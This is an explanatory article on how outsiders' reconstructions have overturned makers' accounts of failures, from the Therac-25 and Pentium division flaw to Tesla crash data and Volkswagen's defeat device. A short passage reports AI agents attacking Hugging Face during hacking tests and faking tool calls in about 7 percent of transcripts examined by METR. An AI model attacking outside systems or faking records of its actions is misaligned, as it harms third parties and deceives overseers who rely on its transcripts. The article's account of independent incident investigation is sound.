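# Outside reconstructions that overturn official accounts of technical failures

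## Official accounts, outsiders and reconstructions: the notions defined

An outside reconstruction is an account of how a machine or program failed, worked out by someone who does not answer to its maker or operator. The maker usually explains the failure first. It holds the designs and logs, employs the people who understand them, and may be the only party able to examine what happened, but it also has reason to protect its sales and reputation and to avoid lawsuits. In several well-documented cases, an outsider has shown that the first explanation was wrong. A hospital physicist reproduced a fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, that its manufacturer had failed to reproduce. University engineers drove Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads and measured far more pollution than the official tests had recorded. Researchers have begun to attempt similar reconstructions with AI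 systems, whose records are mostly kept on the developer's own computers.

A Florida lawsuit against the carmaker Tesla illustrates most of these notions. In April 2019 a Tesla whose driver said he was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, hit a young couple standing beside a parked truck, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, wanted the "collision snapshot", the car's record of what its cameras had detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by the Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have this record. In October 2024 a hacker working with the plaintiffs searched a copy of the memory of the car's Autopilot computer. He found key data from the crash and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot within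 moments of the collision. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

An *official account* is the explanation of a failure given by the organisation that made or ran the system, or by an authority relying on that organisation. Tesla's statement that it had no snapshot was part of one. Authorities often have little choice but to rely on the organisation. Two months after the crash, David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's lead traffic homicide investigator, took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre, where a Tesla technician copied files for him and said they were corrupted. Any police finding about the missing data would have depended on Tesla's own reading of it.

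An *outsider* is a person or body that the organisation does not control. The hacker, known online as greentheonly, was one. A police force or a regulator can also be one, until it adopts the maker's explanation as its own.

*Reconstruction* means rebuilding the conditions, sequence or causes of a failure from tests, measurements, parts, code or records. For example, Greentheonly used the recovered data to make an annotated video of the last moments before the crash. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. How much a reconstruction can prove depends on its *fidelity*, or how closely its conditions match those of the original failure. A video made from the car's own data has high fidelity as to what the car detected, but it gives no direct evidence of what the driver saw.

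To *overturn* an official account is to show that a specific claim in it is false, or that the evidence for the claim does not support it. Greentheonly overturned Tesla's claim about the data, but not its other main claim, that the driver alone was to blame.

### Leaks, whistleblowers, audits and replications

Several other activities can undermine an official account without reconstructing what happened. A leak gives outsiders an organisation's own documents, and a single memo may immediately expose a false statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines whistleblowing as disclosure by a member of an organisation about illegal or unethical activity inside it. Its effect depends on where the person worked and whether others believe them. A reconstruction depends much less on the person, since anyone with the same memory copy and skill could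 repeat what greentheonly did.

Unlike a reconstruction, an audit does not require an accident to have happened. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A company could meet every standard the auditor checks and still misdescribe one crash. The two activities can overlap, because Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after significant incidents, and such a review might well include a reconstruction.

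Replication is the concept closest to reconstruction. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" for obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. Scientists do both to learn whether a finding holds up, whereas a reconstruction concerns a single event in one system. Rerunning a program on the inputs it had when it failed closely resembles a reproducibility check, but a negative result means less, because a fault that did occur may show up only once in ten thousand runs and not appear in a hundred reruns.

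### Degrees of being an outsider

Independence is a matter of degree, and more independent outsiders tend to have less access. Brundage and colleagues describe this dilemma in AI, where a company's statements about its own systems draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while third parties may have no conflict of interest but often see too little to assess the risk.

Hobbyists with no connection to the case are the furthest outside. Nobody sets their questions or edits their answers, but nobody gives them evidence either. Greentheonly had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, cloning their data and posting his findings. Hobbyists have this kind of access only while the maker leaves the product open, and he told the Post that Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. He spoke anonymously because he feared retribution,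 and he did not testify, so the jury never heard him questioned.

Academics have instruments, colleagues who look for their mistakes, and salaries that the maker does not pay. They usually work on a product that anyone could buy, without the internal documents, and a laboratory that depends on industry for grants or data loses some of its independence. Journalists can persuade insiders to talk and can compare court files, as Thadani and Siddiqui did when they revealed the hacker's role. But they seldom test anything themselves, and readers have to trust the description when a source is anonymous.

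A customer or victim may own the failed machine, will remember the event, and can sue for the records. But they also have a stake in who is blamed, and the maker can offer them money for silence. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon said that Tesla had tried to avoid a trial by offering a confidential settlement, which they refused. Had they accepted, the snapshot might never have become public.

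The litigant's paid expert has the powers of a court behind him and must defend his conclusions under cross-examination, but one side chooses and pays him. According to Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site, the plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who specialises in accident reconstruction, to recover the data from the Autopilot computer. Electrek also reports that when the plaintiffs used their legal right to ask Tesla for the snapshot, the company said the snapshot did not exist. A right to demand records is useful only if the other side produces them, and in this case the decisive access came from having the control units, which the Highway Patrol had kept for five years before the plaintiffs' lawyers got them back.

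People can also change roles. Greentheonly began as a hobbyist, but by the time he opened the memory copy he was helping one side of a lawsuit, on terms both sides had negotiated.

Outsiders cannot recover and examine many AI models as they could a chip. A developer can let the public use a model while keeping the model itself on its own servers, so outsiders need an invitation to look deeper. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that use tools and pursue goals with little human oversight) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. OpenAI then admitted three researchers to its premises for six days, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is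 based on records of about 1,300 agent runs, which no hobbyist could have obtained.

Under the terms, OpenAI set the range of dates under investigation and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. Its investigators also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A hobbyist who doesn't need the company's future cooperation has no such reason to hold back.

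The inside and outside accounts were not wholly separate either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is an official account based on the company's own reconstruction and informed by the METR and Redwood assessment. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check the claims in it. Agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigators had never spoken.

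### Three possible results

A successful outsider may have shown that a factual claim is false. This is the clearest result, as with the Tesla data, which the company said it lacked but actually had. The claim has to be precise enough to be disproved. For example, recovering the data from the Autopilot unit did not show that the technician was wrong to call Riso's files corrupted, because the technician said he had worked on a different unit, the one behind the car's central screen.

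Showing that a claim lacks support requires less evidence than disproving it, but also establishes less. Suppose a manufacturer says that its machine cannot have injured a patient because tests found no fault, and an outsider points out that the tests never included the sequence of keys the operators pressed. The tests no longer support the manufacturer's claim, but the claim may still be true. The same standard applies to outsiders. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers insisted that Tesla had withheld the snapshot on purpose. Judge Beth Bloom ordered Tesla to reimburse the cost of retrieving the data but did not find "sufficient evidence" of intent, which leaves the accusation unproved but does not show that it is false.

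The hardest task is to replace the official account with a fuller explanation, which must fit both the evidence that disproved that account and all the other evidence. In the Tesla case, the official account was certainly false, but the plaintiffs could only partly explain what had happened to the data. The car had automatically sent the snapshot to Tesla, received an acknowledgement, and marked its own copy for deletion. It is less clear what then happened to Tesla's copy. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement that the data had been on its servers throughout.

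Even with the video in evidence, the two sides disputed the cause of the crash. Tesla's lawyer said the recording proved that the driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed the car failing to warn him that the road was ending. The jury held Tesla 33 percent liable, and Tesla said it would appeal.

### Four routes to the evidence

The most direct way to reconstruct a failure is to run the same system again under the same conditions. This was easy with the arithmetic flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, because anyone with the chip could type in the same division and get the same wrong answer. It is hard when the failure depended on timing, a rare input, or a version of the system that no longer exists.

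An outsider who cannot recreate the failure can still measure or dismantle the product without the maker's cooperation, as engineers did when they fitted instruments to Volkswagen's cars. Outside measurements establish what a product does, but often not why it does it.

Recovering records means finding the logs, images or messages that the system left behind. Unlike a rerun, these records can date from the event. They can also disappear or change, sometimes when someone tries to read them. Moore, for example, told the court that powering up the Autopilot unit would launch automatic processes in the memory that held the snapshot.

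The last route is to inspect the internals, meaning the source code of an ordinary program or the inner workings of an AI model. This offers the best chance of explaining why the system behaved as it did, but the maker usually restricts it more than any other route.

### AI models and the records they leave

These routes need some adapting before anyone can apply them to AI. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers, standards and regulations and finds no clear, consistent definition of "AI model". It proposes that a current *model* consists of its architecture, the plan of its calculations, and its trained parameters. The parameters are numbers, most of them called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. An AI *system* is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

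The distinction between a model and the system built on it can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour.

A *model snapshot* is one fixed version of a model's weights. A product name doesn't identify a snapshot, because a company can replace the model behind the name without changing the name. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An outsider who tests a chatbot a month after an incident may therefore be testing a different snapshot. Even with the right snapshot, the output may differ from the original, because language models normally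 pick their words partly by chance, so a faithful reconstruction usually requires running the same test many times.

The nearest thing to a flight recorder is the *transcript*, the stored record of a run. It contains the inputs, the outputs, the tool calls (instructions by which the model operates other software) and, where the developer keeps it, the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before or between its actions. Most of the transcripts METR examined were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Bengio and colleagues note that the chain of thought can indicate how the model reached its answer. It is still text that the model generated, and it may omit or misstate what drove the behaviour. One way to look for such omissions and errors is resampling, which restarts the model from a chosen point in the transcript.

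What an outsider can do depends on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* adds the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes). Brundage and colleagues place a gray-box level in between, which may include chains of thought or samples of internal logs. They report that most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

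METR has asked for much more. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, its team could read transcripts and question nine researchers, but it could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators therefore had to rely on the records, and in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they found tool calls that the agents had faked.

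## Running the failed machine again

The strongest evidence against an official account comes from an outsider who has the failed machine and can make it fail again on demand. The maker can then repeat the test on its own machine, so nobody has to trust the outsider's theory of what went wrong. Outsiders reproduced failures this way with the Therac-25 in 1986 and the Pentium in 1994. When a Lauda Air jet broke up over Thailand in 1991, nobody could safely repeat the failure in a real aircraft, so a lot depended on how closely a simulator matched one.

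### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Both treatments began with an electron beam. To make X-rays, the machine used about 100 times as much current and aimed the beam at a metal target and a filter, which greatly weakened it before it reached the patient. For electron treatment, a turntable replaced these parts with magnets that spread the beam. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position, the patient would get a massive overdose.

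The previous model had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against such mistakes, but AECL left much of this work to the Therac-25's software. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that the company's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no justification.

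Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25 overdosed six people, while AECL continued to assure hospitals that it was safe. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) quotes a letter from September 1985, when AECL was modifying machines after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in which the company claimed to have improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. That December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red burn on her hip. AECL answered the hospital's questions with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused it, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff had already considered chemotherapy and the wires in her heating pad, and they settled on "cause unknown". Their physicist later wrote that they had not suspected an overdose because of the safety improvements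 AECL had described.

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for electron treatment on his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen confirmed the settings. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The display showed that the machine had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine often paused like this, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. He died of complications five months later.

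Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent engineering firm found no sign of one. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, checked the machine's calibration and found nothing wrong, and the centre began treating patients again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. The machine displayed Malfunction 54 again, and the man died within three weeks.

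Hager took the machine out of service and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After many attempts they got the message to appear, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise typing quickly enough to produce the fault at will. He then measured the dose at about 804 rads, but the radiation had overwhelmed his instrument. After adjusting it, he concluded that the true dose was above 4,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed for the first Tyler patient.

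An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam. The engineers who visited in March had probably failed to reproduce the error because they also typed too slowly. They had the right machine, but they did not know that the speed of a correction mattered, and they had little reason to hurry during a careful test.

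Speed mattered because several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data. One part stored what the operator typed. A second waited until she had finished entering the data, looked up the beam settings for the chosen mode, and began to adjust the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. During this time, a delay routine ran repeatedly and was supposed to detect any edits. But it checked for them only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its first pass, so it missed any edit made during a later pass. A third part, which positioned the turntable, did use the corrected entry.

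A practised operator could change "x" to "e" and return to the bottom of the screen within those 8 seconds. The screen then showed electron treatment and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent tasks act.

Hager's test proved that AECL was wrong to call an overdose impossible, but it could not have revealed the race condition. The explanation of the race condition comes from a description AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration. Leveson and Turner tried to clarify that description and say it leaves some questions unanswered. The exact doses also remain uncertain. Clinics that simulated the fault measured very different doses because the software set the beam's initial pulse rate differently on different machines.

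A second physicist, Frank Borger at the University of Chicago, then found the same bug in the older Therac-20, which shared some of the software. At first he could not reproduce the error. But he had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then worked normally for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found by experimenting that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on. Borger's result suggests that the software had been unsafe before AECL came to depend on it, and that the old hardware had hidden the problem.

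### The Pentium division flaw

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor while studying twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. He was adding up their reciprocals on several computers and comparing the results. On 4 October 1994, as he recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), he noticed that the results from a Pentium and an older Intel 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the discrepancy to a single faulty calculation, 1 divided by 824,633,702,441.

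The chip was one of several possible causes. Nicely had already found errors caused by his compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, so he repeated the division in another programming language and in a spreadsheet, but the error remained. It also appeared on a second Pentium with a different manufacturer's motherboard, and it disappeared when he disabled the part of the chip that handles decimal arithmetic. A 486 with the same type of data connection as the Pentium machines gave the right answer. Finally, on 22 October, he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply store, and it produced the same error.

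Intel's support desk had no explanation for him, so on 30 October he emailed computer writers and magazines and asked them to test their own machines. Intel had discovered the flaw months earlier and was already preparing corrected chips. It officially acknowledged the flaw but said it hardly mattered, and offered replacements only to customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy.

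The fault was in a table that the Pentium used for division. The chip worked out a quotient in steps, as in long division. At each step it used the leading digits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit of the answer, which could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let a later step correct a digit that was slightly too large. But five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later steps to correct. The chip very rarely reached those entries, because only divisors with a long run of ones in their binary digits could lead to them.

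Tim Coe, an engineer who designed similar circuits at another company, worked out much of this from a published list of 23 wrong reciprocals. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, credits him with a model of the divider that predicted most of the known errors and led him to much larger ones. The best known is a division that anyone with a calculator program could try:

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33382045 (correct)

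4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33373907 (flawed Pentium)

Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 should give back 4,195,835. On a flawed Pentium, the result was 256 too small. The chip made this mistake every time, so Intel could not suggest that users had misread a passing glitch. Ken Shoemaker, one of the Pentium's engineers, thought that much of the public anger arose because people could reproduce the error so easily.

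Nobody could tell from the bad divisions how the table had come to be wrong. Intel blamed a script that had left out a few entries while copying the table into the chip. Pratt wondered in 1995 whether the mistake was mathematical, and Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) supplies physical evidence for this. Shirriff read the pattern of transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. The missing entries followed a boundary that someone had calculated wrongly, which is hard to explain as a copying error. He suspects that Intel's statement was "technically true but misleading" because the script was a program that generated the table using the wrong formula.

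### How often would the Pentium fail?

Everyone could now see the flaw, and the argument moved to how often it would affect an ordinary user. Intel published its answer on 30 November in Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). The paper assumed that every combination of digits was equally likely, which gave one error in 9 billion divisions. It also assumed that a spreadsheet user performed 1,000 divisions a day, so an error would occur once in 9 million days, or roughly 25,000 years. Intel's published figure was 27,000 years, which would fit a year of about 333 days of use.

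On 12 December IBM (1994) announced a figure of 24 days. Its researchers argued that the numbers in a spreadsheet are not random. Computers store decimals such as 4.1 and 1.1 as binary approximations, so subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 gives a number very slightly below 3, which contains the run of ones that triggers the flaw. IBM estimated that about one divisor in 1,000 could trigger the flaw and that such a divisor would produce an error with one dividend in 100,000, which together give one error in 100 million divisions.

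IBM also rejected Intel's estimate of 1,000 divisions a day. It assumed that a 90-megahertz Pentium carried out 75 million instructions a second and that one in 16,000 was a division, or about 4,687 divisions a second. Fifteen minutes of calculation a day would then involve 4.2 million divisions. At one error per 100 million divisions, a user would get an error about every 24 days.

The two companies disagreed about both the error rate and the amount of use, and the effects of these assumptions can be separated by combining them in all four ways:

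| Error rate | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | about 25,000 years | about 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | about 270 years | about 24 days |

IBM's estimate of the error rate was 90 times Intel's, but its estimate of daily divisions was 4,200 times Intel's. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how people used spreadsheets, which no test of the chip could settle.

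This was also IBM's weakest assumption. Gwennap pointed out in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994) that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions whenever it recalculates. A division that comes out right once on a Pentium always will, so repeating it adds no new chance of error. He also thought it absurd that a typical user would keep a spreadsheet calculating for 15 minutes a day, since most spreadsheets recalculated in a fraction of a second. IBM's error rate ignored whole numbers, which are the most common in practice and cannot directly trigger the flaw. Over 80 percent of the errors fell beyond the sixth digit, where few spreadsheet users would notice them.

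IBM also had a commercial interest. It bought Intel's chips but sold its own competing PowerPC processors, and it used the study to justify suspending sales of Pentium computers. Gwennap called the suspension a marketing ploy. IBM's motive is a reason to check its figures, though the objection about repeated divisions would hold no matter who had published them. Intel had a motive too, since a low estimate would help it avoid a recall.

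Nicely, who had no commercial interest in the chips, thought Intel's analysis somewhat optimistic but much more realistic than IBM's. He noted that none of roughly a million Pentium owners had reported the error before him in over a year of use. His college later left flawed chips in two public computers and offered a reward to anyone who encountered the bug without trying to. Nobody claimed it in five years. This is good evidence against IBM's estimate of an error every 24 days, but it does not rule out errors that people failed to notice, because the chip gave no warning when it divided incorrectly.

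Some users faced a higher risk. Gwennap calculated that engineering programs could perform 100 million divisions a day, enough for an error about every three months even at Intel's rate. Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, started with the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results at random. He found 12 errors in about 50 million divisions, or one in 4 million, far above even IBM's rate. He explained in a Stanford University press release that Intel had assumed random data, whereas he and IBM assumed random programs. Few people's work resembles either assumption, and Edelman (1997), a mathematician who analysed the flaw, wrote that evaluating the risk to users "may very well be infeasible".

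Intel agreed to replace all the chips about a week after IBM's announcement, at a cost of $475 million. Outsiders had proved that the Pentium could not divide reliably and that Intel's estimate of one error every 27,000 years depended on assumptions that did not fit every user, but they had not shown that the average user was in danger.

### Lauda Air Flight 004

On 26 May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing out of Bangkok when the thrust reverser on its left engine opened. The reverser, meant for use only on the ground, redirects the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The co-pilot exclaimed that it had deployed, and 29 seconds later the cockpit recording ended with the sounds of the aircraft breaking up. All 223 people on board died.

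Boeing at first said that a reverser could not open in flight because an interlock prevented it, according to *The Lauda Air B767 Accident*, a summary by a research group at Bielefeld University. Boeing also claimed that pilots could control the aircraft if a reverser did open. It had demonstrated this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, in a test flight at 10,000 feet and about 220 knots, with the engine idling. For higher speeds, the FAA had accepted Boeing's analysis. Engineers generally believed that faster flight would make control easier, since an aircraft's control surfaces have more effect at speed.

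The airline's founder, Niki Lauda, was a former racing driver and a qualified commercial pilot. He did not answer to Boeing, but he was not neutral, because his mechanics had worked on the left reverser system 13 times since August 1990 in response to recurring fault messages. About a week after the crash, he flew a 767 simulator in London and opened a reverser in flight. The Seattle Times' *Lessons From Doomed Flight* (1991) reports that he found the aircraft easy to control and concluded that something else, perhaps a bomb or a fire, must have caused the crash.

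His conclusion was wrong because the simulator's programmers had treated an open reverser as controllable even at high altitude and thrust, so the simulator could only reproduce Boeing's assumption. Other airlines tried the same experiment. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee's *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), the official Thai report, calls their results erroneous because training simulators lacked the data needed to recreate the flight.

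The investigators then needed a better simulator, and only Boeing could readily build one, so the US National Transportation Safety Board asked it to on behalf of the Thai committee. Fire had melted the flight data recorder's tape, so the starting conditions came from a memory chip in the left engine's control unit: 24,700 feet, 78 percent of the speed of sound, and climbing power. Boeing's first version, in June, used wind-tunnel data from 1979 and assumed that the open reverser would reduce the aircraft's lift by 10 percent. In this simulation, pilots had enough time to recover. The investigators noted that this did not fit the cockpit recording, on which a trained crew appeared to have lost control.

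Boeing then ran new wind-tunnel tests with a model shaped like the 767. The reverser sent a plume of air across the front of the wing, which disturbed the airflow and took away much of the lift on that side. At full climbing power, the loss of lift was about 25 percent. In September Boeing reprogrammed the simulator with the new data, and its chief 767 test pilot tried again. He could recover only by turning the wheel and pressing the rudder fully the other way within 4 to 6 seconds, depending on what he did with the right engine. If he waited longer, the aircraft rolled past 90 degrees and dived.

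Lauda flew the reprogrammed simulator in Renton, near Seattle, that month. "If it deploys in the air, you crash," he told reporters. His claim was stronger than the test results, since the test pilot had recovered when he reacted quickly enough. But the test pilot knew what was coming, and airlines did not train their pilots to use full controls in that phase of flight. The committee concluded that a crew that was not expecting the deployment could not have controlled the aircraft.

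The September simulation matched the accident more closely, but it still had a large gap because Boeing had extrapolated to 78 percent of the speed of sound from wind-tunnel tests run at about 30 percent. The committee listed three unknowns at the higher speed: whether the reverser's plume would grow or shrink, how badly the airframe would shake, and what effect air spilling from the idling engine's inlet would have. Boeing argued from "engineering judgment" that the plume would be smaller and the real loss of lift below 25 percent, but it planned no high-speed tests. Austria's representative in the investigation objected that this ignorance "should not be allowed to persist".

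The simulation still undermined Boeing's second claim. Boeing had never used flight or wind-tunnel tests to check its belief about high speeds, and the best available data now contradicted it. The new figure for lost lift came from fresh measurements. The result would have been much weaker evidence if Boeing had simply raised that figure until the simulated aircraft crashed. But the simulator could not establish exactly how much lift the real aircraft lost, or what its crew did in those seconds.

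Tests of real parts contradicted the first claim, that a reverser would not open in flight. On a hydraulic test rig at Boeing, contamination in a valve could make the reverser open without a command if hydraulic pressure was present. A system meant to close a loose reverser could supply that pressure. In August 1991, the FAA ordered airlines to disable the reversers on 767s with this type of engine. The tests established a possible cause, but the committee never identified what had opened the reverser on Flight 004.

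### What made the re-runs possible

Hager and Nicely could run their tests because they had access to working machines. Hager's hospital could take its Therac-25 out of service without asking AECL, and Nicely could check his result on a computer in a shop. The Lauda investigators had only wreckage, and the valve that controlled the left reverser was missing from it for nine months, until strangers handed it in for a reward. By then someone had partly taken the valve apart and put it back together, and there was soil inside.

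Having the machine was not enough to reproduce the failure, since AECL also had a Therac-25 and could not make it fail. Hager had the operator, who had seen Malfunction 54 twice and could repeat her own keystrokes at her own speed. The staff at Yakima had the machine but could not recreate the treatment arrangement, because by the time they recognised the patient's burn as abnormal, they had thrown away the trays that shaped her beam. Nicely could trace his error without a witness by rerunning his program over smaller and smaller ranges until only one pair of primes was left.

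The last condition is that repeating the same inputs must reproduce the fault. The Pentium's fault always recurred this way. The Therac-25's depended on timing, so Hager had to learn the right data-entry speed before he could show it to anyone. Some faults are harder to reproduce, including AI failures that appear only in some runs. Shirriff describes early Intel 386 processors that multiplied wrongly only at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency, so the same multiplication could give the right answer at another temperature.

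## Measuring and dismantling a product from outside

If a problem occurs every time people use a product, outsiders do not have to recreate a particular accident. They can buy or rent the product, measure what it does, and compare the result with the maker's account. Engineers did this with Volkswagen's diesel cars and with an ignition switch that General Motors dealers sold for $30. In the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the leak was deep underwater in the Gulf of Mexico, so outsiders could measure it closely only after BP, the oil company responsible, released a video.

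### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in the United States, it must show in a laboratory that the car's NOx emissions stay within a legal limit. The car runs on rollers, known as a dynamometer, while the driver follows a published pattern of speeds for about 31 minutes. Because the pattern is fixed, results are comparable and anyone can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know in advance exactly what the test will look like.

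European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx that European standards allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to find out how diesels performed in the United States, where the limit was stricter. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 but, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), was awarded about $69,000. The request specified the types of exhaust treatment to test. CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, acknowledges in its slides that "serendipity played a major role" in what followed.

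*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of two rented vehicles and one obtained from a private owner. It calls them Vehicles A, B and C, but the first two were a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat with the same 2-litre engine. The Jetta had a trap that stored NOx and needed regular cleaning with fuel-rich exhaust. The Passat injected a urea solution into the exhaust to break down the NOx. Vehicle C, a larger vehicle from another manufacturer, also used urea.

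The team put a portable laboratory in each vehicle to sample the exhaust, measure its flow and calculate the NOx emitted per kilometre. The equipment, driver and passenger together weighed a little over 300 kilograms in each Volkswagen. The routes included a Los Angeles motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres.

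The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, tested the two Volkswagens on its own rollers, and both passed easily. The limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre:

| Vehicle | Official test in CARB's laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (Jetta) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Passat) | 0.016 g/km, under 40 percent of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
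| C | not tested | around or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Portable equipment can be inaccurate, so the team checked it by running it on the Passat in CARB's laboratory alongside the permanent instruments. Over the official test, the permanent instruments measured 0.018 grams per kilometre and the portable system measured 0.015. The portable system read slightly low, so its error could not have caused the large excess measured on the road.

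Other innocent explanations also fit the evidence poorly. The team had scanned the cars for fault codes and found none. Exhaust treatment works worst when cold, but the team started every route with a warm engine. It also changed drivers between repeat runs. The Los Angeles city route closely followed the streets on which regulators had based the official test. The load made the cars only about a tenth heavier than in the laboratory.

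Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Jetta's NOx trap might fill up while the car was burning soot out of a separate filter. The car did burn off soot on some drives, which roughly doubled its motorway emissions, from 0.41 to 0.81 grams per kilometre. But even the lower figure was more than nine times the limit. The Passat met the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control, so its equipment could evidently work outside a laboratory. The researchers limited their conclusions to the three vehicles they had tested and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

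### A year of technical excuses

According to the trade publication Automotive Fleet, Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. The university's report came out that May. For the next year the company told CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the excess emissions came from technical problems and unexpected driving conditions.

This explanation was hard to dismiss at first. Urea treatment needs hot exhaust, and engineers already knew that it worked poorly in slow traffic. Vehicle C had also exceeded the emissions limit in the mountains. The road tests had shown a large gap between laboratory figures and emissions in real driving, but an honest manufacturer with badly designed equipment could have produced a similar gap.

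In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled cars for what it presented as a repair. CARB tested them again, in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited improvement. It then widened its tests to determine the exact cause and why the cars' diagnostic systems were not reporting the high emissions. None of the technical problems Volkswagen suggested could explain the results.

Unlike the university, CARB could also block sales. Volkswagen needed approval from both regulators to sell its 2016 diesels, and it became clear that they would refuse until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted only then, in September 2015, that it had installed software that recognised an emissions test. US law calls this a *defeat device*, which is anything that weakens a car's emission controls in normal use without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine.

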